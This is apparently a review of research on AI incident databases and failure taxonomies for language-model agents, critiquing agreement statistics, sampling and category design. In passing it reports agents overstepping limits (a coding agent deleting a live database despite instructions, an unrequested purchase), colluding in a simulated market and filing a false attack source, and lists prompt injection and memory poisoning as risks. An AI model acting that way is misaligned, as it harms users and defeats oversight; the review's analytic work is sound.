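Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, classified 1,331 incidents involving children, of which 1,143 came from the OECD's monitor, 141 from AIAAIC, a repository of AI incidents and controversies, and 47 from the AI Incident Database. Two annotators independently labelled a random sample of 150. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance as kappa does, was 0.73 for harms and 0.67 for failure modes. When the annotators couldn't confirm from a report that harm had occurred, they could flag a plausible worst case, and kappa for these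 flags was only 0.58. Jiao and colleagues treat all their findings about failure modes as provisional.

The gap between 0.73 and 0.67 is small, but one would expect it with press reports, which usually describe a harm in more detail than its cause. Annotators had particular trouble separating violations of a setting's norms from breaches of regulation or governance, two categories that together contain 625 of the 1,331 incidents. Both count as deployment failures, however, so confusing them doesn't change the total for that group. It contains 779 incidents, compared with 196 for failures of the model itself.

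Assigning each incident only one failure mode could affect that comparison more. At a school near Baltimore, an AI weapons detector mistook a bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed a student. Jiao and colleagues classified this as a reliability failure, which belongs to the model group. Their rule is to choose the failure most directly involved in the harm. But nobody had confirmed the alert before police responded, and that missing check seems at least as directly involved as the false alarm. Choosing it would have moved the incident to the deployment group.

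The sources probably bias the totals in the opposite direction. A journalist can find out that a company offered a chatbot to 13-year-olds, but seldom why the model gave a particular answer. Press reports will therefore tend to support labels for deployment failures even when a model defect also contributed. The study mainly concludes that harms to children mostly accompany deployment and misuse failures. This may well be right, but these records would favour that conclusion even if it were wrong.

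Mylius estimated from spot checks that the automatic severity rating differed from a human's by one or two points in about 20 per cent of incidents. A few ratings differed by much more, sometimes because the reports were sparse or inconsistent. Some of this may be ordinary disagreement between raters. In MIT AI Incident Tracker's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts rated ten incidents, and their agreement on severity was just 0.31 by weighted kappa, which penalises large differences more than small ones.

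Several of the eight language models in that test matched or exceeded the experts' score. But the comparison favoured the models. The team scored the experts against each other's first attempts, but scored the models against labels the experts had agreed on after discussion, which should contain fewer mistakes. On the EU AI Act's risk levels, four models agreed with the experts less often than chance would predict. The team then revised the prompt until Claude Opus 4.6 reached the human score, but only on the same ten incidents. Researchers are already using the tracker's automatic ratings as data. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) starts from 44,940 of them, 30 for each of 1,498 incidents.

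Two other small comparisons of language models with human raters had differing results. In *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), a language model agreed with people about injuries from autonomous vehicles slightly better than people agreed with one another (average kappas of 0.69 and 0.56), but there were too few pairs of raters for a real test. In *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024), three researchers applied a taxonomy of AI security incidents to five cases. Their agreement averaged 0.71, while ChatGPT's agreement with them was about 0.55. The researchers disagreed most about harms, on which two of them had much less background than the third, so harms aren't always easier to classify than other parts of an incident.

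### Checking the OWASP Top 10 against incidents

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) publishes a ranked list of the ten most important security risks in software built on language models. Companies use it to decide which risks to test for and defend against. About 29 practitioners voted on the 2026 list, and *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (Lambros and Wilson, 2026) compares their votes with a ranking based on public records.

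Of the 7,714 records collected, 6,639 received usable labels: 6,297 from three databases of software vulnerabilities and 342 from AIAAIC. Three language models independently assigned each record to one of 20 candidate risks or marked it as outside the taxonomy.

They measured precision, the share of a category's labels that are correct, by checking 323 labels by hand and adding evidence from a larger set of human labels. Precision was 93 per cent for prompt injection but only 13 per cent for "vector and embedding weaknesses", which concern the numerical form applications use to store text for searching. The models confused these with poisoned data. Precision for exposure of an application's hidden instructions was 31 per cent, partly because attackers often extract those instructions to write a better prompt injection, so the incident fits both categories.

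Raw counts would therefore be misleading. If models assign 100 records to a risk category with 13 per cent precision, about 13 belong there. If the models also found only half of the true cases, the real number is about 26. Lambros and Wilson used a statistical model that makes both corrections and accounts for the uncertainty in them when ranking the risks. They describe the correction for low-precision categories as upward, which is a mistake, because correcting for low precision lowers a count and only correcting for missed cases raises it.

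The corrections are much weaker for the AIAAIC records. None of the 323 checks covered them, so the statistical model used a default assumption about precision, with an average of 50 per cent. For 16 of the 20 risks, it also used an assumption that the language models had found only about 1 per cent of the true cases in this group, and that assumption can multiply a count by about a hundred.

The experts' ranking and the incident ranking agreed only weakly, with a weighted kappa of 0.20. The 90 per cent interval runs from −0.16 to 0.57, so the true agreement could be no better than chance or fairly good. Only 17 of the 20 risks had enough data for the comparison, and most of their positions in the incident ranking were uncertain by ten places or more. These are the five largest mismatches:

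| Risk | Experts' rank | Incident rank |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 12 |
| Persistent memory poisoning (corrupting what an agent remembers between tasks) | 4 | 16 |
| Exploiting the interface that connects a model to its tools | 7 | 16 |
| Misinformation | 13 | 2 |
| Using a language model as a weapon | 17 | 8 |

Lambros and Wilson offer a reasonable explanation for each. Developers already defend against prompt injection, so fewer successful attacks reach the public record. Memory poisoning and attacks on tool interfaces are too new to appear often in the records. The high rank for misinformation depends heavily on AIAAIC's deepfake cases, many of which fit several categories. For example, a deepfake video made for political propaganda is misleading and also a weapon, and it may have bypassed a text-only filter.

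The paper nevertheless calls the expert ranking "robust", because four other sets of model labels didn't improve on the incident ranking. This test can't support that conclusion, since relabelling the records shows whether the incident ranking is stable, not whether the experts voted well. Three of the four models were also among the original labellers. The paper calls all four "frontier" models, but they date from 2024 or 2025.

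The human labels used in these tests have problems too. One author labelled all 1,200 records in the reference set, first without seeing the models' votes and then again after seeing them. The first labels differed from the models' consensus 75 per cent of the time, but the final labels differed on only 553 records, or 46 per cent. If the first figure covers all 1,200, the reviewer switched to the models' answer at least 347 times. Some of these changes were probably corrections, but others may have been deference to the models. A second reviewer could help distinguish the two.

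About 95 per cent of the records are vulnerability reports, which may describe flaws that nobody exploited, and their number depends on what security researchers look for and choose to disclose. The experts judged importance, which also includes how bad an attack could be. The weak agreement therefore doesn't show that the experts were wrong, but it does mean that OWASP can't cite these records as confirmation of its list.

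Both authors help lead the OWASP project, so they had an interest in finding that the list held up. They still reported the weak agreement prominently, published the labels the reviewer chose before and after seeing the models' votes, and asked for independent review. The final list isn't independent evidence either, because it combines the two rankings and gives the experts' votes three-quarters of the weight.

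### Two ways of handling evidence about agents

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) separates demonstrated flaws from actual harm. In June 2025, researchers showed that a specially written email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data, but no customer is known to have been harmed. In July 2025, a coding agent on the Replit platform reportedly deleted a company's live database despite repeated instructions not to change anything. The registry includes both events but marks only the second as realised harm.

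The 487 records come from 602 candidates, after the removal of duplicates. Each record needs a source the team could retrieve and a word-for-word quotation supporting the entry, and the team set aside 52 leads that lacked such support. The quotation shows that the source made the claim, but the claim could still be false.

| How the event became public | Records | Realised harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in real use | 110 | 92 |
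| Failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Vulnerability disclosed by a researcher or company | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

Overall, 38 per cent of the records involve realised harm. If researchers had published twice as many disclosures and demonstrations with the same results, the figure would be about 24 per cent, even if agents behaved no differently. Kumar and colleagues therefore warn against treating the 38 per cent as a measure of risk. They give the same warning about their finding that harm occurred in 54 per cent of records about fully autonomous systems and 8 per cent of those about assistants, because most of the assistant records are disclosures or demonstrations.

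*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* covers only cases of actual failure or harm. Wang and colleagues found 950 candidates in AIAAIC and the AI Incident Database, read the linked reports and kept 695. They sorted these into 12 failure modes according to what the people involved could know, see, stop or undo. For example, a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen without asking. This is a "boundary violation", because the agent did more than the user had requested.

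Two authors independently labelled 139 incidents, and kappa ranged from 0.74 to 0.93 across the 12 modes. These scores are higher than those for failure modes in the study of children's incidents, perhaps because readers can more often tell from a news story whether a user could stop an agent than why the agent failed. But, as with MAST, the annotators had helped to write the definitions, here over more than sixteen rounds. Some scores must also be based on few cases. "Limited visibility", in which users can't tell what an agent is doing, occurred in 38 of the 695 incidents, so the sample probably had about eight.

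The registry has no comparable scores. A second person checked every record but could see the first person's labels, and Kumar and colleagues rightly don't present this check as a measure of agreement. They also disclose that their employer sells security products for agents, which makes an independent check of the labels more important.

Wang and colleagues also screened 280 of the 2,775 records outside their candidate list to estimate how many relevant incidents their search had missed. They found 23 that belonged in the study. At that rate, the search missed about 230, or a quarter of all eligible incidents in the two repositories. All 23 fitted the existing failure modes, which is encouraging, although the people who judged the fit already knew the taxonomy.

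Missing information limits both projects. Wang and colleagues used only two levels of autonomy because reports rarely contained enough detail for more. The registry uses four levels, but lets annotators enter "unknown" when a source doesn't contain the answer. In 390 of the 487 records, the sources don't show whether a safeguard worked, and the field for the agent's access to tools is "unknown" in all 487.

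## Whether categories carry over to other models and systems

Liu and colleagues spent more than 700 person-hours on their taxonomy for coding agents, so a team with a new agent has good reason to reuse an existing one. But annotators may be unable to apply the old definitions to the new agent's traces, or the agent may fail in ways that no category describes. A label may also fit but mean something different in the new setting. Even if the definitions work well, the failures may occur in different proportions, so a developer who relies on the published counts may fix the wrong problems.

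### MAST on two unfamiliar systems

Cemri and colleagues tested MAST on OpenManus and Magentic-One, two general-purpose agent systems they had not used to develop it. They report a kappa of 0.79. Based on their methods section, this is probably agreement between human annotators, not a score for o1.

The figure also seems to come from very few traces. Of the 21 traces that people labelled, 15 came from the earlier rounds, leaving six for the new systems. At two or three labels per trace, six traces would have about 15 labels, or roughly one for each failure mode. This is some evidence that people who know the definitions well can apply them to unfamiliar systems, but too little to show that any particular mode can be labelled reliably in those systems.

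Cemri and colleagues conclude that MAST captures failures in diverse systems without modification, but agreement between annotators doesn't measure how many failures a taxonomy covers. Suppose a website logs an agent out halfway through a task and the agent has no password. None of MAST's 14 modes describes this, so both annotators answer "no" for all 14 and agree perfectly. Kappa could stay high even if half of a new system's failures were like this, as long as the annotators agreed about the other half.

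A test of how well a taxonomy covers failures should start with people describing the failures in their own words. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* did this for debates in which several models discuss a question over several rounds. Three annotators explained what had gone wrong in each of 200 failed debates before they saw the taxonomy. Of the errors they described, 93.4 per cent matched one of its detailed labels and 98.1 per cent matched one of its six broad categories. But the debates came from the same collection the researchers had used to build the taxonomy, so the result doesn't show how well the taxonomy covers other systems.

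### A taxonomy from papers and bug reports

*Why Agentic Workflows Fail* directly estimates how much MAST leaves out. Its own taxonomy draws on papers and on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report bugs. The researchers first searched five years of papers, up to mid-2025, for failures of systems in which a language model plans, uses tools and revises its work. They found 397 and developed a first set of categories from them by open coding. They then searched GitHub and, among about 7,000 results, found 467 bug reports and proposed fixes, which described 1,196 separate failures in 229 projects. When GitHub failures fitted no existing category, the researchers added a new type only if several of them shared a mechanism.

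The final taxonomy has 65 failure types. Thirty-four are "agentic", such as misusing a tool, and 22 are "non-agentic", such as an outage in an outside service. The other nine are "mixed", for cases in which the agent and outside conditions both contributed. Annotators also record the stage of work at which the failure arose and the capability it involved. A second person, who couldn't see the earlier labels, labelled samples from both sources, with these kappas:

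| Label | GitHub (150 failures) | Papers (80 failures) |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic, non-agentic or mixed | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Stage of work | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| Capability | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Failure type | 0.65 | 0.72 |

For a choice of one type among 65, a kappa of 0.65 is respectable.

The researchers then looked for a MAST counterpart to each type. Sixty-three per cent of the GitHub failures, and 67 per cent of those from papers, belonged to types with no counterpart. The researchers also examined 50 randomly chosen failures one by one and judged that MAST could not express 39 of them (78 per cent). The type-by-type mapping had left 33 of the same 50 (66 per cent) without a counterpart. The two methods agreed on 36 of the 50, a kappa of only about 0.32. By both methods, well over half of the failures fall outside MAST, but the methods often disagree about which ones.

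MAST's purpose probably explains much of the gap. Nearly half of the GitHub failures were non-agentic, and MAST has no failure mode for an outage. In the flight case, its labels could describe how the agent handled the empty field but not the fee service that produced it. All 14 MAST modes have a counterpart among the 65 types, but MAST makes finer distinctions about coordination between agents. The researchers warn that their comparison concerns what each taxonomy can express under their chosen mapping, and that broader scope doesn't prove better diagnosis. MAST is likely to miss many failures for a team with a single agent that uses many outside services, but the figures are less relevant to a team that runs groups of agents with assigned roles.

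The researchers tested their taxonomy's coverage by freezing it and repeating the literature search for July 2025 to September 2026. Twelve new studies supplied 69 failures, and all but one, "context collapse", fitted an existing type. Freezing the list first was good practice, but the test was fairly easy. The taxonomy includes general types for failures whose source is clear but whose mechanism is not, and these can cover cases that the specific types miss. All the new failures also came from papers. A different source would probably have been a harder test, since "input formatting failure" accounts for 65 of the original GitHub failures and none of those from papers.

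### Adapting MAST to agents that operate a computer

If a taxonomy fits poorly, researchers can edit it. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, adapted MAST to single agents that look at a screen, click and type. These are the main changes:

| MAST failure mode | Change | Category for computer use |
|---|---|---|
| Disobeying the task specification | Kept | Specification violation |
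| Premature termination | Kept | Premature stop |
| Step repetition | Split | Planning loop, or repeating an action that has no effect |
| Mismatch between reasoning and action | Reinterpreted | Clicking the wrong thing, or giving a tool the wrong arguments |
| Loss of conversation history | Reinterpreted | Losing track of earlier steps |
| Conversation reset, ignored input, information withholding | Merged and reinterpreted | Losing track of earlier steps |
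| Disobeying the role specification | Removed | None |

Dong and colleagues redefined "information withholding" as a lapse of memory, because a single agent has no other agent to withhold information from. The new category is sensible, but its frequency isn't comparable with the original's. Their change to "unaware of termination conditions" looks like a mistake. In MAST, it means failing to recognise that the task is finished, but they moved it into the category for stopping too early, which is nearly the opposite problem.

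Before diagnosing any failures, Dong and colleagues checked whether the agents had really failed. They took 150 traces that the automatic graders of five public benchmarks had marked as failures. Two language models judged every trace, and two groups of people independently reviewed 104 of them, including every trace on which the models had disagreed. The graders had wrongly marked 23 of the 150 traces as failures (15.3 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of 10.4 to 22.0).

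In 16 of these cases, the agent had completed the task, but the grader rejected a valid result. The other seven tasks were impossible as set. One required the agent to report the battery level of a virtual computer that had no battery data, and some web searches ran into a CAPTCHA. There was too little evidence to decide another five cases.

These mistakes matter for any taxonomy that relies on benchmark results. An annotator who believes that a run failed will probably assign it a failure mode, even if the agent succeeded. The error rate also varied between benchmarks. None of the 24 verdicts from WorkArena, a benchmark of office tasks, was clearly wrong, compared with five of 23 from each of two web benchmarks. If an agent seems to fail in different ways on two benchmarks, grading errors could therefore explain part of the difference. The audit didn't include runs recorded as successes,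 so the number of failures that graders missed is unknown.

Of the 122 genuine failures, 108 fitted the adapted categories, six fell outside them and eight were ambiguous. The most common category, with 36 cases, was repeating an action that had no effect. One agent clicked "All results" 27 times while the page showed "No results".

MAST's agreement score doesn't apply to the edited definitions. The two language models agreed fairly well about whether a verdict was right (a kappa of 0.71), but much less about the diagnosis (0.41). Computer-use traces may be harder to diagnose than MAST's, or the new boundaries may be less clear. To apply one boundary, annotators must decide whether an agent repeated an action because it had no other plan or because it didn't notice that nothing had changed, and the screen can look the same in both cases.

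### When a label changes its meaning

Social scientists say a test has measurement invariance if it measures the same thing in the same way in different groups. Suppose a questionnaire measures sociability by asking how often people talk to strangers. City dwellers meet more strangers than villagers, so they will score higher even if they are no more sociable. The comparison will be wrong even if everyone answers honestly and consistently.

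A failure taxonomy is invariant if annotators are equally likely to give a label to the same kind of failure in any system, and equally unlikely to give it to a run without that failure. "Information withholding" could easily fall short of this because withholding information is not always a failure. In MAST's login example, the phone agent should have told its supervisor about the username, but a seller's agent in a negotiation should usually keep its lowest acceptable price private.

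Suppose that in each of two systems, agents fail to share something they should in 20 per cent of runs. In half of the remaining runs, the second system's agents correctly keep a price private. Annotators who label every unshared fact as withholding will report 20 per cent for the first system and 60 per cent for the second, even if they agree with one another on every trace.

*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* has real examples of such changes in meaning. In more than 2,500 runs, agents with private information cooperated on legal work, negotiated contracts or took part in auctions. The researchers compared each of their 20 failure modes with MAST:

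| Relation to MAST | Failure modes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The same failure occurs in both settings | 5 | Submitting work before a colleague has replied |
| A more acute form of a MAST mode | 6 | Treating another agent's report of evidence as the evidence itself |
| The MAST mode changes meaning | 2 | Revealing private information |
| No MAST counterpart | 7 | Colluding with other buyers |

Both modes in the third row reverse what MAST counts as a failure. MAST lists withholding information, but in one mode the agent discloses information it should have kept private. In a lease negotiation, a seller's agent was told to keep its minimum price of $350,000 private, but included it in a message confirming the deal. The lease still passed every check on the outcome. MAST also lists disobeying the task specification, but in the other mode the agent obeys an instruction it should have set aside.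 In simulated security incidents, an agent with private instructions to cover up the source of an attack received proof of the true source and still filed the false one. An annotator using MAST who read only those instructions might find nothing wrong.

The researchers also claim that three MAST modes, including step repetition, don't arise when each agent keeps its own record of the conversation. This seems too strong. Some of their agents kept asking other agents for material after learning that it was unavailable, and some teams never stopped making enquiries. The researchers classify this as "delegation without integration", but an annotator using MAST's codebook might reasonably call it step repetition. That mode probably seems absent partly because of the categories they chose.

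A team could check whether a label means the same thing in two systems by collecting traces with that label from both and asking experts, for each trace, whether the agent should have acted differently and what repair would have helped. If the usual answers differed between the systems, the team would need two labels. It would also have to examine unlabelled traces, because annotators might recognise a failure in one system and miss it in the other.

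### Whether the proportions persist

MAST's category proportions changed as its dataset grew. In the final version, step repetition moved from third place to first (15.7 per cent of labels), followed by a mismatch between reasoning and action (13.2 per cent) and unawareness of termination conditions (12.4 per cent). Incorrect verification fell from 13.6 to 9.1 per cent. AG2, MetaGPT and ChatDev supplied 1,357 of the 1,642 final traces, so the overall figures mostly describe those three systems.

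Systems fail in quite different ways. AppWorld's agents often stopped too early, while OpenManus tended to repeat steps, though Cemri and colleagues caution that the systems worked on different tasks. Their comparison of MetaGPT and ChatDev is better controlled, because both attempted the same set of programming tasks. MetaGPT had 60 to 68 per cent fewer failures in the first two groups, system design and inter-agent misalignment, but 1.56 times as many in verification. A developer who moved from ChatDev to MetaGPT would need to change which failures to tackle first.

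Changing the model also changes the failure profile. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet differed by 39 per cent in "system design" failures even though both used the same design, MetaGPT. Some designs may suit one model better than another, but a category that depends this much on the model does not measure design alone.

Newer models have replaced all those in MAST's dataset, so the published percentages are a poor guide to how often a current agent will fail in each way. The definitions may stay useful for longer. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* gave two later models, GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, MAST's 14 modes as a checklist for reviewing their own work, and both solved more programming tasks with the checklist. This suggests that the modes are still useful, but it doesn't show how often each one occurs in the newer models.

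The study of agents with private information used 2026 models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 and Grok 4.6. All of them shared one failure, in that the researchers found no case where an agent went back to a source to check another agent's factual claim. Collusion depended heavily on the model. In a simulated car market, buyers' agents had instructions that encouraged them to coordinate their offers. In one run, agents on Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 refused, while agents in the coding tools Codex and Cursor went along. Each model ran in software designed to work well with it, so the software may account for part of the difference. For this reason, the researchers make claims about which failures occur but not how often.

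*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* separates such effects better by changing one feature at a time and repeating the same questions. On two sets of questions that require several pieces of evidence, letting the agents search for documents reduced the failure rate from 74.6 to 36.4 per cent. Consensus failures, such as agreeing too early, became less common overall but occurred in a larger share of the debates that still failed. A developer who looked only at that share might conclude that tools had made consensus worse.

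Increasing the number of agents from three to seven did not significantly reduce failures, but it led to fewer reasoning errors and more cases in which the group suppressed a correct minority answer. Premature consensus and ignored corrections showed no statistically significant change with team size, assigned roles, hierarchy or model. They may be stable features of these debates, or the comparisons may have been too small to detect a change.

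A category can also carry over to other models and systems because it is broad. Failures to recover from a mistake appeared in 94.9 per cent of the failed debates. A group that ends with a wrong answer has nearly always failed to correct a mistake, so this category would probably be common in any system.

Comparing successful runs with failed ones helps to identify which categories are more informative about failure. The researchers labelled 500 successful debates and found at least one error in 91.2 per cent of them. Reasoning errors were equally common in successful and failed debates, at 35 per cent. "Persistent wrong framing", in which the group keeps misunderstanding the question, appeared in 8 per cent of successes and 60 per cent of failures. A team that finds reasoning errors are common in a new system should check whether they are rarer when the system succeeds.

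### Writing a new taxonomy for each system

Some of the people who built MAST now argue that each system needs its own failure categories. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* describes AdaMAST, in which a language model reads a system's traces and writes the categories. The researchers set only three broad groups in advance: failures of the whole system, of particular roles, and of subject knowledge. The resulting categories included violating a physical law, in a taxonomy for science questions, and misusing negotiating leverage, in one for a simulated marketplace.

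The taxonomies for six domains had an average overlap of 0.14, which is the number of categories two lists share divided by the number of distinct categories across both. Two lists of 20 categories with that overlap would share about five. When the researchers reduced the lists to general failures, such as looping or breaking a format, the average overlap rose to 0.50. This fits the finding by Albayaydh and colleagues that 27 papers converged at the level of broad clusters. Some of the difference between lists may be due to chance or wording, so the 0.14 would be easier to interpret alongside the overlap between two lists written by the model for the same system.

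The researchers used the tailored lists to improve agents in three ways: to guide an automatic search for better designs, to help an agent review its work, and to choose the best of five attempts. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

| Test | Without a taxonomy | With MAST | With a tailored taxonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design search, 655 olympiad problems | 87.9 | 89.5 | 91.9 |
| Self-review by GPT-5, 50 programming tasks | 60 | 68 | 70 |
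| Self-review by Claude Haiku 4.5, 50 programming tasks, three runs | 64.0 | 67.3 | 70.7 |
| Choosing among five attempts, 89 command-line tasks | 61.8 | 68.5 | 73.0 |

In the first two rows, the system without a taxonomy still received free-form criticism. Tailored lists did best in every row, but often by a small margin. Their advantage over MAST was one task for GPT-5 and about five of 150 attempts for Claude Haiku 4.5. The olympiad result is from one search per method, and another search might have turned out differently.

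The researchers tested more directly whether tailoring matters by also trying taxonomies from the wrong domain. In the test in the last row, a taxonomy written for olympiad problems scored 74.2 per cent, slightly more than the matched one. This gain doesn't depend on tailoring, because the selection procedure could ignore unhelpful categories and rely on simple signs such as error messages. Tailoring seemed to help more in the design search, where the matched taxonomy led to 37.8 per cent accuracy on a small set of science questions, compared with 35.6 and 33.3 per cent for two mismatched ones.

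Some evidence also suggests that the model-written categories make sense to people. TRAIL is a set of 117 traces that four software engineers labelled with 20 categories written by hand. The researchers had four language models relabel the traces, once with TRAIL's categories and once with a taxonomy from AdaMAST. For three broad areas (reasoning, planning and system failures), the models' kappa with the engineers was 0.52 with TRAIL's categories and 0.68 with AdaMAST's. Agreement on the 20 detailed categories was only about 0.34, so the result supports the broad areas much more than the individual labels.

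The main drawback is that results are hard to compare. If one team finds that 30 per cent of its agent's failures are "edge-case omissions" and another team's list has no such category, nobody can tell which agent omits edge cases more often. The same problem arises within one project, because AdaMAST revises its list as the system changes. During the olympiad search, 12 of 28 categories stopped appearing. The system may have overcome some of those failures, but a category can also disappear because a revision merged or removed it.

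To compare four versions of the olympiad system, the researchers therefore had to freeze one taxonomy and apply it to all of them. Poor reasoning by the problem-solving agent was the main failure in 67 cases for the starting design and 34 for the design from the AdaMAST search, but its share of failures hardly changed, at 63 and 62 per cent. The frozen taxonomy came from the same search, so it may describe the resulting design's failures better than those of the other three.

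A team can keep results partly comparable across systems by using the same short list of general categories for each and adding system-specific ones beneath them. Whenever it revises the list, it can label a sample of old traces with both versions. If "step repetition" falls from 20 to 12 per cent on the same traces, the new definition caused the drop, and the team will know not to attribute a similar fall to a new model.

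## How the choice of taxonomy shapes later findings

Researchers who publish a failure taxonomy give others a list of failures to count, repair, test for and investigate. If the list leaves out a kind of failure, later researchers can easily overlook it too. Few studies have compared results from two different taxonomies, so the evidence for these effects is uneven.

### Counting with borrowed categories

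Sowietzki, Holter and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Your Advisor*, used MAST to study a cheap language model that can get advice from a stronger one. They ran 50 programming tasks three times in each of several setups. A language model then chose one primary failure mode for each failed run.

| When the cheap model gets advice | Tasks solved | Failed runs due mainly to verification | Failed runs due mainly to ignored input |
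|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 18% | 86% | No advisor to ignore |
| At random moments | 28% | 68% | 16% |
| At moments chosen by a trained controller | 48% | 34% | 58% |

When agents receive well-timed advice, annotators record fewer verification failures and more cases of ignored input, partly because of the categories themselves. If an advisor warns the flight agent that it never found a fee and the agent pays anyway, an annotator could label the failure "ignoring another agent's input". Without the advisor, the same purchase would probably count as a missing check.

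The totals suggest that this happened often. Between the first and last rows, failed runs fell by 45, from 123 to 78, while verification failures fell by about 80, from roughly 106 to 26, so other kinds of failure must have risen by about 35. Sowietzki and colleagues warn that several MAST modes can occur only when agents communicate, so any comparison of failure profiles needs to take into account each arrangement's rules for communication.

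The reviewers also checked 40 of the labels by hand and agreed with 35. They agreed with every label they checked for the cheap model working alone, but with only seven out of ten for the trained controller, the setup that produced the main finding about ignored advice. They did confirm that the cheap model had received relevant warnings and had not acted on them, so the problem is real, even if its exact share is uncertain.

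In *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown*, Jang and Kim (2026) based new measures on a count of MAST failure modes. They studied systems that use up to 100 example tasks to learn which roles the agents should have and which agents should exchange messages. When they moved these systems to a new subject, such as from law to science, accuracy often fell. A language model labelled 100 logs with MAST's categories, and six modes that Jang and Kim associated with roles and connections made up 59.1 per cent of the errors.

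They concluded that a change of subject mainly disrupts roles and the flow of information, but the count only weakly supports this. Six modes already make up 43 per cent of MAST's list, and all the logs came from systems working outside their original subject, so the count can't show that the change caused these failures.

In a separate experiment that tested the conclusion more directly, So and colleagues kept the connections a system had learned for one subject and gave it roles learned for another, then kept the roles and swapped the connections. The wrong roles lowered accuracy by an average of 13.0 percentage points, while the wrong connections lowered it by only 1.2. The MAST count had combined roles and connections, but in this experiment roles clearly mattered, while connections mattered little except on questions that required facts from several documents.

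The new measures score how closely agents keep to their roles and how much they use one another's messages. Neither correlated with accuracy more strongly than about 0.12. So and colleagues take this as evidence that correct answers can hide poor cooperation. It could also mean that the measures miss the parts of cooperation that help solve the task.

### What MAST's repairs show

Cemri and colleagues report that their two changes to ChatDev improved its results by "9.4%" and "15.6%". These are percentage points, equal to three and five more tasks out of 32. On HumanEval, a standard set of 164 short programming problems, the same changes raised the success rate from 89.6 per cent to 90.3 and 91.5 per cent, or about one and three more problems solved. The researchers say the improvements are not substantial.

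A second case study tested AG2 agents on 200 mathematics exercises, with six repetitions. Clearer instructions raised accuracy by about five points with both GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Splitting the work among a solver, a programmer and a verifier helped GPT-4o by a similar amount, but raised GPT-4's accuracy by less than one point, which could easily be chance. How much the design change helped therefore depended on the model.

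These results show that developers who had studied the failures could improve the systems somewhat, but without a comparison to repairs chosen another way, they don't show that MAST's categories are the right ones. Someone who had read the same traces without naming any categories might have made the same changes.

It is also unclear which category each repair addressed. The paper's introduction attributes the 9.4-point gain to giving the chief executive agent the final say, which would be a repair for disobeying a role. According to the appendix, the same changes also included an instruction for the verifying agents to look for unusual cases that might break the program, which would be a repair for poor verification.

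A more convincing test would be to predict which failure mode a change should make rarer. For example, if giving the chief executive agent the final say mostly reduced role violations, that would support treating them as a category. Cemri and colleagues instead found decreases across the different failure modes, a pattern that a general improvement would produce under almost any taxonomy.

How often a failure occurs is a poor guide to which failures to fix, since some don't stop a system from succeeding. In one sample of MetaGPT runs, annotations showed disobedience of the task specification in 33.3 per cent of successful runs but only 16.7 per cent of failed ones. Cemri and colleagues call some other modes more "fatal", including being unaware of when to stop. That mode appeared in no successful runs and in about a tenth of failed runs in both MetaGPT and ChatDev. But the percentages are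 consistent with a sample of only 60 runs, with four cases of this mode. If those four had been distributed among the runs at random, there would be a 15 per cent chance that all of them were in failed runs.

### Repairing a failure or just trying again

A failed run may succeed on a second attempt just because a language model's output varies. *Repair or Resample?* tests whether repairs work better than rerunning the task. The study ran three multi-agent systems on 200 web tasks, collected 536 failures, and sorted them into four patterns drawn from MAST, allowing several patterns per failure.

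| Pattern | MAST modes it draws on | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Violation of a task constraint | Disobeying the task specification | 0.70 |
| Repeated or stalled progress | Step repetition; being unaware of termination conditions | 0.37 |
| Unresolved runtime condition | Failing to ask for clarification; task derailment; errors and timeouts added | 0.72 |
| Inconsistent plan, action and outcome | Mismatch between reasoning and action | 0.69 |

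The researchers say they kept the four most common combined patterns, and none of these comes from MAST's verification group. But in MAST's final dataset, missing and incorrect verification together account for 17.3 per cent of labels, more than the MAST modes behind any of the four patterns except repeated or stalled progress. Some verification failures may fit the four patterns' definitions, such as declaring success after an action has failed, but readers can't tell from the new counts how common poor verification was.

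The three annotators agreed least on the label for repeated or stalled progress. A fourth then reviewed all the failures and could overrule the other three. This reviewer added the label to 86 failures where none of the others had used it, or 30 per cent of the 288 that had it in the end. The reviewer may have been right, but the total depends heavily on one person's judgement.

The researchers then tried six ways to repair the failures:

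| Method | Attempts per failure | Failures repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Run the task again | Up to 3 | 37 (6.9%) |
| Ask the system to reflect on its failed answer | Up to 3 | 23 (4.3%) |
| Add general advice from a critic | Up to 3 | 20 (3.7%) |
| Return to a random step with a general instruction | 1 | 20 (3.7%) |
| Return to the last step with a general instruction | 1 | 7 (1.3%) |
| Return to a suspicious step with a specific instruction | 1 | 108 (20.1%) |

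The last method uses the four patterns. Fixed rules flag signs of each pattern, such as a repeated action or an unresolved error, and a language model confirms or rejects the result. The software replays the recorded run up to the suspicious step. It gives the agent the pattern's name and the evidence from the trace, asks it to revise that step, and lets the run continue.

General reflection and criticism therefore did no better than running the task again, while specific diagnosis repaired almost three times as many failures with fewer attempts. This is good evidence that locating a problem and describing it to the agent helps, but not that the four categories help. The diagnosis method differed from the random-step method in both the step it chose and the instruction it gave, and the researchers did not test these separately. An agent told "this page returned an error" might recover just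 as well without being told that the error was an "unresolved runtime condition". Giving some agents the evidence alone, and others the evidence with a wrong category, would show whether the category name helped.

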